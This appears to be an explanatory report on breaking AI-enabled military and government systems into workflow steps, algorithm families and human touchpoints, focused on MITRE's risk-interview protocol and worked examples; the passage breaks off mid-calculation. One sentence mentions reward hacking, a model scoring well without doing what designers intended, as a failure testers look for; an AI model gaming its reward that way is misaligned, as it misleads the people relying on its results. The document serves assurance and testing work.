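# Breaking AI-enabled mission systems into workflow, algorithms and human roles to find assurance risks

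## What it means to take an AI-enabled mission system apart

An AI-enabled system consists of people, data and software, with artificial intelligence performing at least one function. Armed forces and government agencies use such systems to search aerial photographs for weapons, watch computer networks for intrusions and sort applications from the public. Before an organisation relies on one, somebody has to judge whether it will do its job without causing unacceptable harm. One way to do this is decomposition, in which an engineer or auditor writes down the steps that lead from incoming data to an effect in the world, the kind of algorithm used in each step, and the points where people supply input, check output or make decisions. Examining these parts separately is intended to make weaknesses easier to find.

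### What a model's score leaves out

Suppose a supplier reports that its image-recognition model is 95% accurate, and an official asks whether the system that uses it is safe. The figure does little to answer the question, because it describes only how the model performed on a set of test examples. The Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications a model makes "over a specific dataset".

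An invented case shows how much can happen between that fact and the outcome. A military force wants to find mobile missile launchers before they fire. Each day its drones bring back 10,000 image tiles, ten of which show a launcher. The model flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the empty tiles. On an average day that makes 9.5 correct flags and about 500 false ones. Let s be the share of launchers the model flags, f the share of empty tiles it flags by mistake, and p the share of all tiles that contain a launcher. The proportion of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is then

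precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is 0.001, precision is about 1.9%. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of the tiles correctly but find no launchers. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general.

An analyst then has to review the flags. If she can examine 200 a day, takes them in no particular order and never makes a mistake, about 300 flags go unexamined and she finds fewer than four of the ten launchers. The system as a whole therefore catches 37% of the launchers, even though the model still flags 95% of them. In some real systems, the share of alerts that are genuine is much smaller than in this invented example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites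 measurements from one large centre for monitoring computer networks, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The force could make its model stricter, but the model would then miss more launchers. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) works out this trade-off for the screening of whole populations.

All of this assumes that the model does as well in the field as in the test, which it may not. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost straight overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence scores implied 90%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a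 news report on the test. Simpson blamed the training data. An operator with only the confidence scores would have had no warning that the program was performing badly.

Such failures can occur anywhere in a system's range, not only at the edges, where testers usually look for them. Aircraft designers know from physics that behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound. Most machine-learning models have no comparable theory, and bad results can be scattered among ordinary conditions. In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the Defense Department therefore expects testers to measure worst-case performance separately from the average.

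A poor score can also mislead, because a weak model may still make the whole system safer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask how much safer a system becomes when an imperfect AI serves as a second check on people. Suppose an analyst overlooks one launcher in ten and a mediocre model overlooks three in ten. If their misses are independent and the analyst searches as carefully as before, the two together overlook only 3%. If the analyst checks only what the model flags, the two overlook at least 30%. Coming to rely on the model in this way is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two cases, because the model is the same in both.

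### The parts and their names

The *mission problem* is what an organisation is trying to achieve, stated without reference to the AI meant to help. For the invented force, it is "find launchers before they fire". "Classify drone images correctly" would be a poor statement of the problem because it assumes drones and a classifier, and a model could do it while the launchers kept firing.

The *workflow* is the sequence of steps that people and machines take to get from input data to an effect in the world, here from the drone's flight to a strike on a launcher. A *human touchpoint* is any point in the workflow where a person supplies input, checks, decides, overrides or receives the output. Examples are the analyst's desk and the planning room where somebody chose which valleys the drones would photograph, though a software diagram would probably omit the planning room.

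An *algorithm family* is a broad class of AI method. The simplest family consists of hand-written rules, as in a conventional spelling checker. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers, as they do for cancer screening. Unsupervised learning searches unlabelled data for patterns or oddities, as in fraud detection. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that need a sequence of choices, such as steering a robot, where success only becomes clear at the end. Generative AI produces text, images or other media in response to a request.

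Testers need to know which family an algorithm belongs to because each family fails differently. The Defense Department's guidebook treats hand-written rules as "just software", open to standard software testing. With reinforcement learning, testers must look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. People often use generative models for jobs they weren't trained to do, so testers must also find out which jobs the models do reliably. The family also affects whether the department's 2024 manual applies, because the manual concentrates on supervised learning and leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

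Three more terms concern what can go wrong. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the first two from the US military's safety standard. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm to people, property or the mission. The 300 unexamined flags are a hazard. *Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its probability. In this case, that means how bad it would be if a launcher among those flags fired on a base, and how likely that is. *Assurance* means grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk. A trial in which analysts with a normal day's load found nine launchers out of ten would supply some of those grounds. The scope matters because a trial in a desert gives little reason for confidence about a forest.

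### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually focus on a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and acts. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot proceed until they act, as when an officer must approve a strike before a missile is launched. A person *on the loop* can step in while the system runs but need not act for it to continue, like an operator who watches a drone follow its planned route and can redirect it. A person who has neither role is *out of the loop*.

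The labels can mislead when people apply them to whole systems. The launcher system has "a human in the loop" because an officer approves every strike, but no human looks at the roughly 9,500 tiles the model leaves unflagged each day, which include a launcher about every other day. The label also doesn't indicate the quality of the human's judgement. It applies equally to an officer with eight seconds and a blurred photograph and to one with an hour and three independent reports.

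Autonomy is also distinct from AI. Autonomy means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is one way for the machine to do it. A missile that steers itself by hand-written rules is autonomous after launch but uses no machine learning. A language model that drafts memos for an officer to rewrite is AI with very little autonomy. The Defense Department has a separate guidebook for autonomous systems, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

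### Four stages of automation

Older scales of automation placed a whole system on a single line from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be more or less automated regardless of the others. The launcher system, set out this way, swings back and forth:

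| Step in the workflow | Stage | Algorithm family | Person's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones photograph the search area | Acquiring information | Hand-written rules | On the loop |
| Model flags suspicious tiles | Analysing information | Supervised learning | Out of the loop |
| Analyst examines flagged tiles | Analysing information | None | In the loop |
| Officer decides whether to strike | Selecting a decision | None | In the loop |
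| Missile flies to the coordinates | Carrying out the decision | Hand-written rules | Out of the loop after launch |

"How automated is it?" has no single answer here. Analysis is partly automatic, the decision is entirely manual, and its execution is automatic again.

Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The analyst used to search photographs for launchers, but with the model she spends her day dismissing false alarms, which may call for different skills.

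The four stages are a way of sorting functions, not a theory of how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accept that models of this kind may not describe operators in complex systems. They agree with the researcher Kaber that outcomes probably depend on more than how people process information. A table like the one above can therefore record that an analyst checks the flags without being evidence that she checks them well.

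### Where the habit comes from

Splitting up work to understand it is much older than machine learning. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, researchers have long used task analysis to break a job into steps and ask what the worker must perceive, know and do at each one. In cognitive task analysis, they extend this to thinking and try to establish how people assess a situation and choose what to do, often under stress. Designers use the results to decide what a display should show or what a machine should take over.

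The military version, mission engineering, treats the mission itself as the system that engineers study, as Dahmann, Giachetti and colleagues explain in *Mission Engineering*. The Defense Department's *Mission Engineering Guide* (2023) describes a mission in two layers. A *mission thread* sets out the tasks and events in order, without specifying how they happen or who performs them. For a long-range strike it might run find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, where "fix" means pinning down a location and "assess" means checking the result. A *mission engineering thread* then assigns people, systems and organisations to those tasks. If the force replaces a team of photo analysts with a classifier, only the assignments change, so engineers can compare the old and new arrangements against the same mission thread.

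They make the comparison with measures at three levels. The guide's example is a mission to stop an enemy ground offensive. Success might mean that the territory under friendly control has not shrunk. Effectiveness might be the number of enemy units that still reach friendly troops in formations of platoon size or larger. Performance might be the number of air sorties flown against the enemy's follow-on forces. The enemy could still take the ground even if pilots flew every planned sortie. A classifier's 95% is also a measure of performance, the lowest of the three levels.

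Mission engineering exists mainly to find gaps in capability and compare ways of filling them. Practitioners need not assign an actor to every task, and they may make assumptions about activities that are not central to their question as long as they record those assumptions. These shortcuts are sensible when choosing between two missiles but dangerous when looking for hazards, because a hazard may arise in a step that practitioners thought too unimportant to detail.

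### Describing a system or locating its risks

A decomposition might describe a system, which is useful because it gives the people who built different parts of it, or who must approve it, a shared and accurate account of what happens in what order. Or it might locate risks, by identifying a condition at a particular step or handover that could lead to harm.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has its own method for finding assurance needs. These are properties, such as accuracy or traceability, whose absence could harm the mission or people. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Assurance* that engineers can identify these needs by decomposing the use case, the proposed AI solution and its expected effects. MITRE's interview protocol applies the method.

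The claim is open to serious doubt because system safety, the engineering discipline that grew up around aircraft and other complex machines, treats safety as a property of the whole system that emerges from how its parts interact. *When Openness Fails* (2025) applies that principle to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that prompts, tools and users' working habits shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from them. If that is right, an inspector could find every part sound and still miss the danger. Kapusta and colleagues describe how this could happen with a robot. Security testers check its software for familiar weaknesses, a safety board checks its mechanical parts, and both are satisfied, but neither has asked whether doctored sensor data could make the robot move dangerously.

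The launcher system suggests that the objection is strong but not decisive. Every row of the table is correct, yet no row shows that the system misses most of the launchers. No single part is at fault, because the overload comes from the combination of the rarity of launchers, the model's rate of false alarms and the analyst's working speed. But someone who compared the number of tiles leaving each step with the number the next step can handle would find the problem at the handover from model to analyst, and could find it before a launcher fired. A decomposition can therefore locate a risk that belongs to no single part, provided that it records what passes between the parts and someone makes this comparison.

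The test for each of the eight cases that follow is therefore whether splitting the system into steps, algorithms and touchpoints led anyone to the place where harm could begin. An accurate description alone does not meet that test, nor does finding the place by some other route.

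## MITRE's interview protocol: describing the system

MITRE runs an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, to help federal agencies test systems that use AI. According to FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*, the lab tests systems with simulations, experiments with human operators and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Before designing a test, staff interview the people responsible for the system to learn what it does and which failures would matter. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) wrote the guide to that interview, *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)*, dated October 2024 and posted by MITRE in 2025.

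The protocol has four phases: UNDERSTAND, IDENTIFY, DISCOVER and PRIORITIZE. In the first, an interviewer helps the *stakeholder*, the person or team that brought the system to the lab, break the system into parts and write them down. The other three phases are for listing assurance needs, looking for needs the stakeholder has overlooked, and ranking all the needs by risk. The lab sets aside about six hours for all four phases, in two sessions of two to three hours on separate days.

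Before the interview, the lab emails the stakeholder a questionnaire that takes 15 to 30 minutes and asks for it back at least two days ahead, along with any slides or papers about the system. The questionnaire covers the mission problem, sector, application area, stage of development and algorithm. The interview then covers the workflow, human touchpoints and expected effects, so the interviewer can press for detail on them. The guide contains a script for the interviewer to read aloud, and Ward and colleagues intend that any responsible person with a little context could use it to run the interview.

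### The eight steps

UNDERSTAND has eight steps, and the answer to each fills one field of a short form, the *Use Case Description*.

The interviewer starts by asking for a one-paragraph summary of the mission problem. Ward and colleagues advise keeping the stakeholder focused on goals at this point and leaving how to achieve them for later. If a stakeholder replies "we classify aerial photographs", the interviewer should ask why anyone wants them classified. The blank form does not quite fit this advice, because it labels the field "task performed or assisted by the AI capability". An interviewer who followed that wording could record classifying photographs as the mission.

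The stakeholder next picks the system's sector from a list of sixteen options. Fourteen are fields such as national security, health or emergency management, and two are "other" and "domain-agnostic". Ward and colleagues adapted the list from the United Nations' classification of the functions of government to suit the work they see most often, for example by giving intelligence its own entry and adding one for space. The answer lets the lab compare the system with others in the same sector.

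In the third step, the stakeholder identifies what the AI does by choosing one of six application areas and adding a more specific description, such as "computer vision / image classification". This also helps the lab find comparable systems.

Stakeholders describe the system's maturity as early development, late development or deployed, or rate it on the Defense Department's nine-point technology readiness scale. A system that exists only as a proposal counts as early development. The interviewer needs to know the stage because people's concerns change as a system matures. For example, a team may worry mostly about labelling errors while gathering training data, and about complaints once the system has a thousand users.

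In the fifth step, the stakeholder lists the workflow's three to six steps in order, describing each in about a sentence and roughly explaining how they connect. The interviewer's questions now turn from the system's goals to how it works: where the data come from, where the system stores them, which steps use an algorithm, and what goes in and comes out. Ward and colleagues give an example in which an AI classifies something, a person validates the result, and the person's feedback is used to retrain the model. The list gives the interviewer and the stakeholder a shared vocabulary for the rest of the conversation and places to attach the human touchpoints.

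The interviewer then asks which methods or algorithms the system uses. The stakeholder picks one or more types from another list of six and again adds a specific name, such as "convolutional neural network", a common design for recognising images. The purpose is to find technically similar earlier cases. This step does not prompt the interviewer to ask how that type of algorithm tends to fail.

Seventh, the interviewer asks about human touchpoints: where and how people take part in the workflow, where they are in, on or out of the loop, and how people and the AI depend on each other. The answer is a list of three to six points, each tied to a place in the workflow, such as "between steps 1 and 2". Ward and colleagues include points where people *should* be able to interact with the system, so a stakeholder can record missing controls as well as existing ones.

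Last, the interviewer asks what the stakeholder would expect to happen if "everything goes right". The answer lists up to six effects, which can be narrow or broad and can include drawbacks that people already foresee. Ward and colleagues' examples include a classifier reaching 95% accuracy, fewer deaths, and the need for extra training. Someone has to explain how the classifier's accuracy would lead to fewer deaths, but the form has no field for that explanation.

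After each of the open questions, on the mission problem, workflow, touchpoints and effects, the interviewer repeats the answer in the stakeholder's own words and invites corrections. This is an easy way to catch misunderstandings between the two of them, but it can't catch a mistake they share. If the stakeholder believes that reviewers look at every photograph when they actually look at a tenth, the interviewer will repeat the false belief and the stakeholder will confirm it. The lab encourages stakeholders to bring colleagues who can speak to the project's assurance concerns, which would help if one of them were a reviewer.

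### The two lists

The table below lists the form's application areas and algorithm types. Entries in the same row are not linked, since a computer-vision system, for example, could use any of the algorithm types.

| Application areas | Algorithm types |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | Knowledge representation and reasoning |
| Natural language processing | Machine learning: supervised |
| Planning and scheduling | Machine learning: unsupervised |
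| Robotics and autonomous systems | Machine learning: semi-supervised |
| Decision aids and predictive analysis | Machine learning: reinforcement learning |
| Other | Other |

"Knowledge representation and reasoning" covers systems that use explicit knowledge of their subject instead of learning from data, including expert systems and most other programs built from hand-written rules. In semi-supervised learning, developers combine a small set of labelled examples with a much larger unlabelled set, which saves the expense of labelling everything.

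Ward and colleagues took both lists from a 2022 MITRE technical report by Reeder, Kotras and colleagues on the future of testing AI in the Defense Department. The department's office for developmental testing sponsored the work to find out what its testers would need as more AI systems reached them. In a slide summary, MITRE's *Future State of Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the team listed first among its findings that statistical measures are useful but "don't address how AI enables the mission". The protocol's order reflects the same concern, with the mission problem first and the algorithm sixth.

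The lists are convenient for filing but of little help to a tester. *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), written a year later by another MITRE team for the same office, instead sorts AI uses into three categories that differ partly in how a tester can check the answers. *Perception* means recognising things in images, sound or sensor data. Testers usually know the right answer for each input, and their main difficulty is variety in the cameras and microphones. *Sensemaking* means extracting, translating or combining information, and here testers often have reference answers that are only nearly right. *Course-of-action generation* means searching many combinations of options for a good plan, as delivery companies do when they choose routes. A tester who knows that a system does perception would ask at once about the cameras, but if she knew only that it falls under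 "computer vision", she would need experience to think of the question.

### Three ways for people and AI to depend on each other

Part of the touchpoint question goes beyond the usual labels of in, on and out of the loop. Ward and colleagues distinguish three kinds of relationship between human and AI work. *Independent* work involves no interaction. In *dependent* work, each side does its own job but has to coordinate with the other or wait for its output. *Interdependent* work is collaborative, and neither side could or should do it alone.

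In a system that sorts aerial photographs of buildings after a hurricane, a planner who decides which towns the aircraft will photograph, without consulting any model, works independently. A reviewer who checks the photographs that a classifier has flagged as showing damage does dependent work, since she has nothing to check until the classifier has run. Her work would be interdependent if the model outlined collapsed roofs, she redrew one of the outlines, and the model revised the others in response.

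These categories record a limit on the reviewer's role that the label "in the loop" leaves out. No crew sets out until she has approved the address, but she sees only the photographs the classifier sends her, so she has no influence over the rest.

### A completed form

Here is the Use Case Description for that hurricane system. The system and all its numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
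| Mission problem | After a hurricane, emergency crews must quickly reach people in damaged buildings. Many roads are blocked, and nobody knows which buildings are damaged. |
| Sector | Emergency management |
| Application area | Computer vision / image classification |
| Maturity | Late development |
| Solution workflow | 1. Aircraft photograph the area. 2. Software crops one image for each building. 3. A classifier marks each building as damaged or sound. 4. A reviewer looks at the buildings marked damaged and rejects false alarms. 5. A dispatcher sends crews to the remaining addresses. |
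| Algorithm type | Machine learning: supervised / convolutional neural network |
| Human interaction | A planner chooses the area (before step 1; independent). The reviewer accepts or rejects each flag (step 4; in the loop, dependent). The dispatcher assigns crews (step 5; in the loop, dependent). |
| Expected effects | The classifier is right about 95% of buildings. Crews waste fewer trips. Crews reach people in damaged buildings sooner. |

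Suppose the storm has passed over 10,000 buildings and damaged 1,000 of them. The classifier is right 95% of the time on both damaged and undamaged buildings. It flags 950 of the damaged buildings and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,000 undamaged buildings, or 450.

The reviewer is there to deal with the false alarms. She sees only the 1,400 flagged photographs, and she is good at her job, though not perfect. She rejects 80% of the false alarms, which removes 360 and leaves 90. She also rejects 5% of the true flags, perhaps because a tree hides the hole in the roof. That removes another 47.5 buildings on average, all of them damaged. The final list compares with the classifier's own like this:

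| | Classifier alone | Classifier and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings on the list | 950 | about 902 |
| Damaged buildings missed | 50 | about 98 |
| Sound buildings on the list | 450 | 90 |
| Share of the list that is damaged | 68% | 91% |
| Share of all buildings sorted correctly | 95% | 98% |

The reviewer has nearly doubled the number of damaged buildings that no crew will visit. Yet accuracy, in the bottom row, rises from 95% to 98% because it counts every error equally, and she adds fewer than 50 of these misses while removing 360 errors of the other kind. An official who measured the accuracy of the whole system, including the human, would still conclude that the review step was a clear success.

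The rise in misses isn't bad luck, and it would happen with any reviewer who ever rejected a true flag. Let s be the share of damaged buildings that the classifier flags, and r the share of those true flags that the reviewer rejects. The share of damaged buildings that reach the final list is

share found = s × (1 − r)

With s at 0.95 and r at 0.05, this comes to 0.9025. Since r can't be less than zero, the result can't exceed s, and even a flawless reviewer wouldn't recover the 50 missed buildings.

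Whether her review makes the system better or worse depends on the mission. It prevents 360 wasted trips but causes 47.5 more misses, or about 7.6 trips saved for every extra miss. If leaving people in a damaged building is more than 7.6 times as bad as sending a crew to a sound one, the crews would do better with the classifier's unreviewed list, provided they had time to work through it. An agency trying to reach injured people would probably accept the extra trips to avoid those misses, but one estimating repair costs might well not.

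The workflow and the touchpoint together show that no person later checks a building the classifier wrongly clears. In step 3 the classifier divides the buildings into two groups, and in step 4 the reviewer looks only at the flagged group. The reviewer could examine some of the 8,600 unflagged photographs, but only about one in 172 would show damage, so random checks would be slow. It would take less work to require a second reviewer to agree before anyone drops a flagged building, which would add a second look at roughly 408 photographs. If the second reviewer had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, misses would fall from about 98 to about 52, and false alarms would rise from 90 to 162. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two reviewers would tend to make mistakes on the same obscured roofs.

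The form has room for the vital fact that the reviewer sees only the flagged buildings, but it doesn't ensure that anyone records it. A stakeholder could have described step 4 as "a reviewer checks the classifier's output", which would fit the form equally well, and most readers would take it to mean that she checked everything. None of the eight questions covers how many items leave each step, how often each person errs, or what happens to the items that a step filters out. In the hurricane case, an interviewer who asked about these things would find the problem in minutes, but one who kept to the script could complete the form accurately without noticing it.

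Ward and colleagues designed the UNDERSTAND phase to gather context for the three that follow, so it would be unfair to treat this as a failure on the phase's own terms. But it is also where the stakeholder describes the system step by step, and anything the description omits will be harder to notice later.

### Generative models

MITRE's list of algorithm types has no entry for generative AI, but the Defense Department's guidebook for testing AI gives it a separate section alongside the forms of machine learning on MITRE's list. A generative system may combine supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and often contains several smaller supporting models.

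Suppose the hurricane agency added a language model to write a daily damage summary for the governor. The stakeholder could tick three kinds of machine learning, since the questionnaire allows more than one choice. This might correctly describe how developers trained the model, but it would group a writing tool with image classifiers and robot controllers. Choosing "other" would group it with everything that didn't fit elsewhere. The stakeholder can still write "large language model" in the space for a specific description, and a human reader would understand. The missing category matters more when the lab looks for similar past cases by matching categories, one of the two methods Ward and colleagues propose to use until they have collected about 25 cases.

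The gap is explained by the date of the source. The slides summarizing the 2022 work are from that September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Ward and colleagues published their guide, language models were familiar enough that they suggested using one to search their archive of cases, but they kept the older list.

A photograph classifier does one job, so a stakeholder only has to name its application area. The summary tool could end up doing many jobs, and the governor's staff might soon ask it which neighbourhoods to evacuate. Adding a new entry to the list would therefore not be enough. To describe such a system properly, an interviewer would also need to find out what people use it for, which may differ from what the stakeholder built it for.

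### When six steps are too few

*T&E of Complex AI Use Cases* (Reeder and Chartnetzki, 2023) describes a system that is hard to fit within the limit of six workflow steps. Reeder was also the lead author of the report that the protocol's lists come from. The system uses a chain of five AI components to help relief workers sort foreign-language documents after a disaster. One turns scanned pages into text, two pick out names and specialist terms, a fourth translates the text, and the last sorts the documents into categories so that the urgent ones come first. An analyst then checks the result.

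Five components and an analyst fill all six steps on the form, leaving no line for the people who collect and scan the documents or the planners who act on them. An interviewer could make room by writing "software reads, translates and sorts the documents" as a single step. That would be accurate, but it would hide the places where Reeder and Chartnetzki expect trouble. They ask about the handovers between components, for instance whether the scanned text is accurate enough for the software to recognise names in it, and whether the translation is accurate enough for sorting.

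Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of the five components handled 95% of documents correctly, their errors were independent, and any one error spoiled a document, only about 77% of documents would come out right (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Real chains can do better or worse. Reeder and Chartnetzki point out that designers can stop some errors by checking one component's output before passing it to the next, and they call setting minimum standards for components "more art than science".

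They also warn that the highest-scoring component may not be the best one for the system. A program that read 99% of characters correctly but garbled people's names could be worse here than one that read 97% and got the names right, because analysts often rely on names and specialist terms to confirm that a document is urgent. A form with one line for the entire chain would not prompt anyone to make that comparison.

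Engineers can draw such systems in much finer detail. *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King et al., 2024) recommends a set of standard engineering diagrams and tests them on a self-driving ground vehicle. One kind of diagram gives each person or component its own lane, so a tester can see which actions belong to the AI and which human decisions come before and after them. Another kind shows the data entering and leaving each AI component. For the hurricane system, this second kind would need two arrows leaving the classifier, one for flagged buildings and one for the rest, and would show that the unflagged buildings bypass the reviewer.

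It is less clear whether the extra detail is worth the effort. Pomales and colleagues had not yet measured how useful testers find the diagrams. They also left systems that combine several AI models, the ones most likely to need more than six lines, for later research.

AI agents make the difficulty worse. An agent chooses its own next action, and agents in a multi-agent system can hand work to each other, so the order of the steps may change between runs. A list of six steps could describe one run accurately and be wrong about the next. The stakeholder could instead write "the agents complete the task", which would always be true, but the interviewer would learn almost nothing from it. An interviewer would learn more by asking which agents can pass work to which, what each can change in the outside world, and where a person can stop them. The answers would make a map of permissions, which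 the form has no place to record.

MITRE keeps the description short so that people can refer to it while they discuss risks and the lab can compare it with other cases. When the lab emails stakeholders to ask them to check the finished description, it explains that its goal is "to be concise and minimize errors". Ward and colleagues also expect three to six steps to cover the key parts of most systems. They are probably right for something like the hurricane system. Its five steps were enough to find the gap in the reviewer's work. The description lacked the number of buildings passing from each step to the next, and adding more steps without those numbers would not have improved it. For a chain of models, an interviewer could keep the main form short and fill in a second one for the step that contains the chain.

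## MITRE's interview protocol: from description to ranked risks

Once the Use Case Description is finished, the interviewer and the stakeholder have an agreed account of the system, but they have not yet listed what could go wrong with it. They do this in the IDENTIFY, DISCOVER and PRIORITIZE phases. The lab then writes a Priority Report, which its testers use to decide what to measure.

### Collecting concerns

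The interviewer opens IDENTIFY by asking which assurance needs concern the stakeholder most, and why. Ward and colleagues sort the possible reasons by source: direct observation, an incident review, inference from experience, policy, a superior, common practice or research. A fault found in an incident review is better evidence than a worry passed down by a commander without explanation. However, the later risk calculation doesn't include the source, so the two count equally unless the stakeholder decides otherwise.

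The interviewer next asks about needs the team has already dealt with, because old problems can return and other teams may want to copy the solution. The next question is what might go wrong after deployment, as more people use the system or the world changes. Ward and colleagues tell interviewers to use this question to challenge assumptions that may hold only during development. For the invented hurricane system, an interviewer might ask whether the reviewer could keep up after a storm that damaged three times as many buildings. Finally, the interviewer asks about anything not yet covered.

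### The AI Assurance Landscape

Stakeholders describe their concerns in their own words, which can be vague. "The crews won't trust it" might mean that the system makes too many mistakes, that nobody can see how it reaches its answers, or that its screens are confusing. Each problem needs a different test. In DISCOVER, the interviewer therefore shows the stakeholder the AI Assurance Landscape, a chart of assurance needs, and asks which entries most closely match each concern.

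| Category | Meaning | Specific needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity-enabled | Meets technical and scientific standards | 7 | Data integrity and quality |
| Effective | Achieves the intended result | 7 | Accurate |
| Secure | Resists unauthorised activity | 5 | Confidentiality |
| Governable | Has rules and processes for oversight | 6 | Compliance |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | 3 | Reduces harm |
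| Accountable | Answers to the people it serves and affects | 5 | Traceable |
| Private | Handles information in ways that protect autonomy and dignity | 4 | Consent |
| Interpretable | Makes its workings and outputs meaningful | 6 | Explainable |
| Equitable | Addresses disparities between people and groups | 6 | Unbiased |
| Human-empowered | Draws on human abilities and serves human goals | 8 | Human control |
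| Civil | Fits social norms and the public good | 9 | Environmentally responsible |

The protocol's report template gives the number of specific needs as 71, but its glossary lists 66. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) also list 66 in *The AI Assurance Landscape*, which explains how they made the chart. They collected about 50 frameworks and reports and began with two of the broadest. They separated ideas that those frameworks had lumped together, such as security and resilience, merged ideas that went by several names, and defined each one. After adding eight more broad frameworks, they tried the chart on stakeholders and sampled the remaining documents until new ones stopped changing it. Some needs appear under more than one category, so the 66 entries have only 49 different names. "Transparent", for example, appears under seven categories, with a different qualification each time.

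Once the stakeholder's own concerns are on the chart, the interviewer presents up to three similar past systems and asks whether the concerns raised about them apply here too. The categories in the Use Case Description should help the interviewer find these systems, but the collection of past cases was still "a future effort" when Ward and colleagues wrote the guide. Until it grows, lab staff have to rely heavily on their own experience to find comparisons.

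The interviewer then goes through all eleven categories, asking about needs that have not come up. This step is slow, but it is the one most likely to reveal something the description missed. For example, one entry under "human-empowered" requires that people know which tasks an AI performs while they are out of the loop. A stakeholder applying that definition would have to acknowledge that nobody looks at the buildings the hurricane classifier marks as sound.

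### From six needs to six ratings

A stakeholder who has collected ten or more needs ranks them by concern and keeps about six. This happens before anyone rates the risks, so a danger that the stakeholder underestimates can drop out without a rating. Ward and colleagues suggest weighing several factors in the ranking, including the resources available to meet each need, but those resources don't show how dangerous it would be to leave the need unmet.

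For each need that remains, the interviewer asks for the worst credible impact of failing to meet it. The stakeholder rates the severity and likelihood of that impact, choosing one of two likelihood scales and using it throughout.

| Rating | Severity of the impact | Likelihood per year | Likelihood per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic impacts | More than 100 times | Once per use |
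| High | Severe or catastrophic: major damage, loss or harm | 10 to 100 times | Between once per use and once in 10 uses |
| Moderate | Serious: significant damage, loss or harm | 1 to 10 times | Once in 10 to once in 100 uses |
| Low | Limited: minor damage, loss or harm | Less than once a year, more than once in 10 years | Once in 100 to once in 1,000 uses |
| Very low | Negligible | Less than once in 10 years | Less than once in 1,000 uses |

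The severity scale and the yearly scale come from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for people who protect government information systems. The guide's fuller wording helps with hard cases. For example, an event that kills someone counts as "high", and several such events count as "very high". NIST also warns that its likelihood is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not a statistical probability.

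The interviewer looks up the two ratings in a grid, or risk matrix, from the same guide:

| Likelihood | Very high severity | High severity | Moderate severity | Low severity | Very low severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
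| Very low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Ward and colleagues include an example in their blank forms, about a system that recommends actions. Its users need to understand its reasoning, a need labeled "explainable", and earlier systems failed because users could not understand theirs. The worst credible impact is rated low in likelihood and very high in severity, which makes it a moderate risk on the matrix.

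The interviewer then asks what level of risk the stakeholder would accept for this need. In the example, the stakeholder answers "low". To compare the two levels, the lab uses a scale from 1 to 9, which leaves room for in-between ratings such as "low to moderate". The risk in the example is moderate (5) and the acceptable level is low (3), so the need is recorded in the report as "above acceptable level (+2)". Ward and colleagues recommend listing the needs with the largest excess first, after which the stakeholder can reorder the list and explain why.

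The script has the interviewer present the matrix and the resulting risk rating before asking about tolerance, so a stakeholder who wants the system to pass can choose a tolerance that matches the rating. The interviewer could avoid this by asking about tolerance first, which would take no extra effort.

Finally, the stakeholder says which ratings would change once the system is in regular use, when end users may have different concerns from the developers. If the priorities change, the report includes a second ranked list for the deployed system.

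### Rating the hurricane system

In the hurricane example, the classifier and the reviewer together leave about 98 of 1,000 damaged buildings off the crews' list. The stakeholder might categorize this as "accurate". The report template calls for an if-then statement, such as "If the system leaves a damaged building off the list and somebody is trapped inside, then no crew comes and that person dies." One death is enough to make the severity high.

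The likelihood needs two more invented numbers. Suppose that one damaged building in 500 holds a person who will die unless a crew comes quickly, and that two hurricanes a year strike the agency's area. The expected number of deaths in missed buildings is then about 0.2 per hurricane, or 0.4 a year. How the stakeholder rates this depends on the scale:

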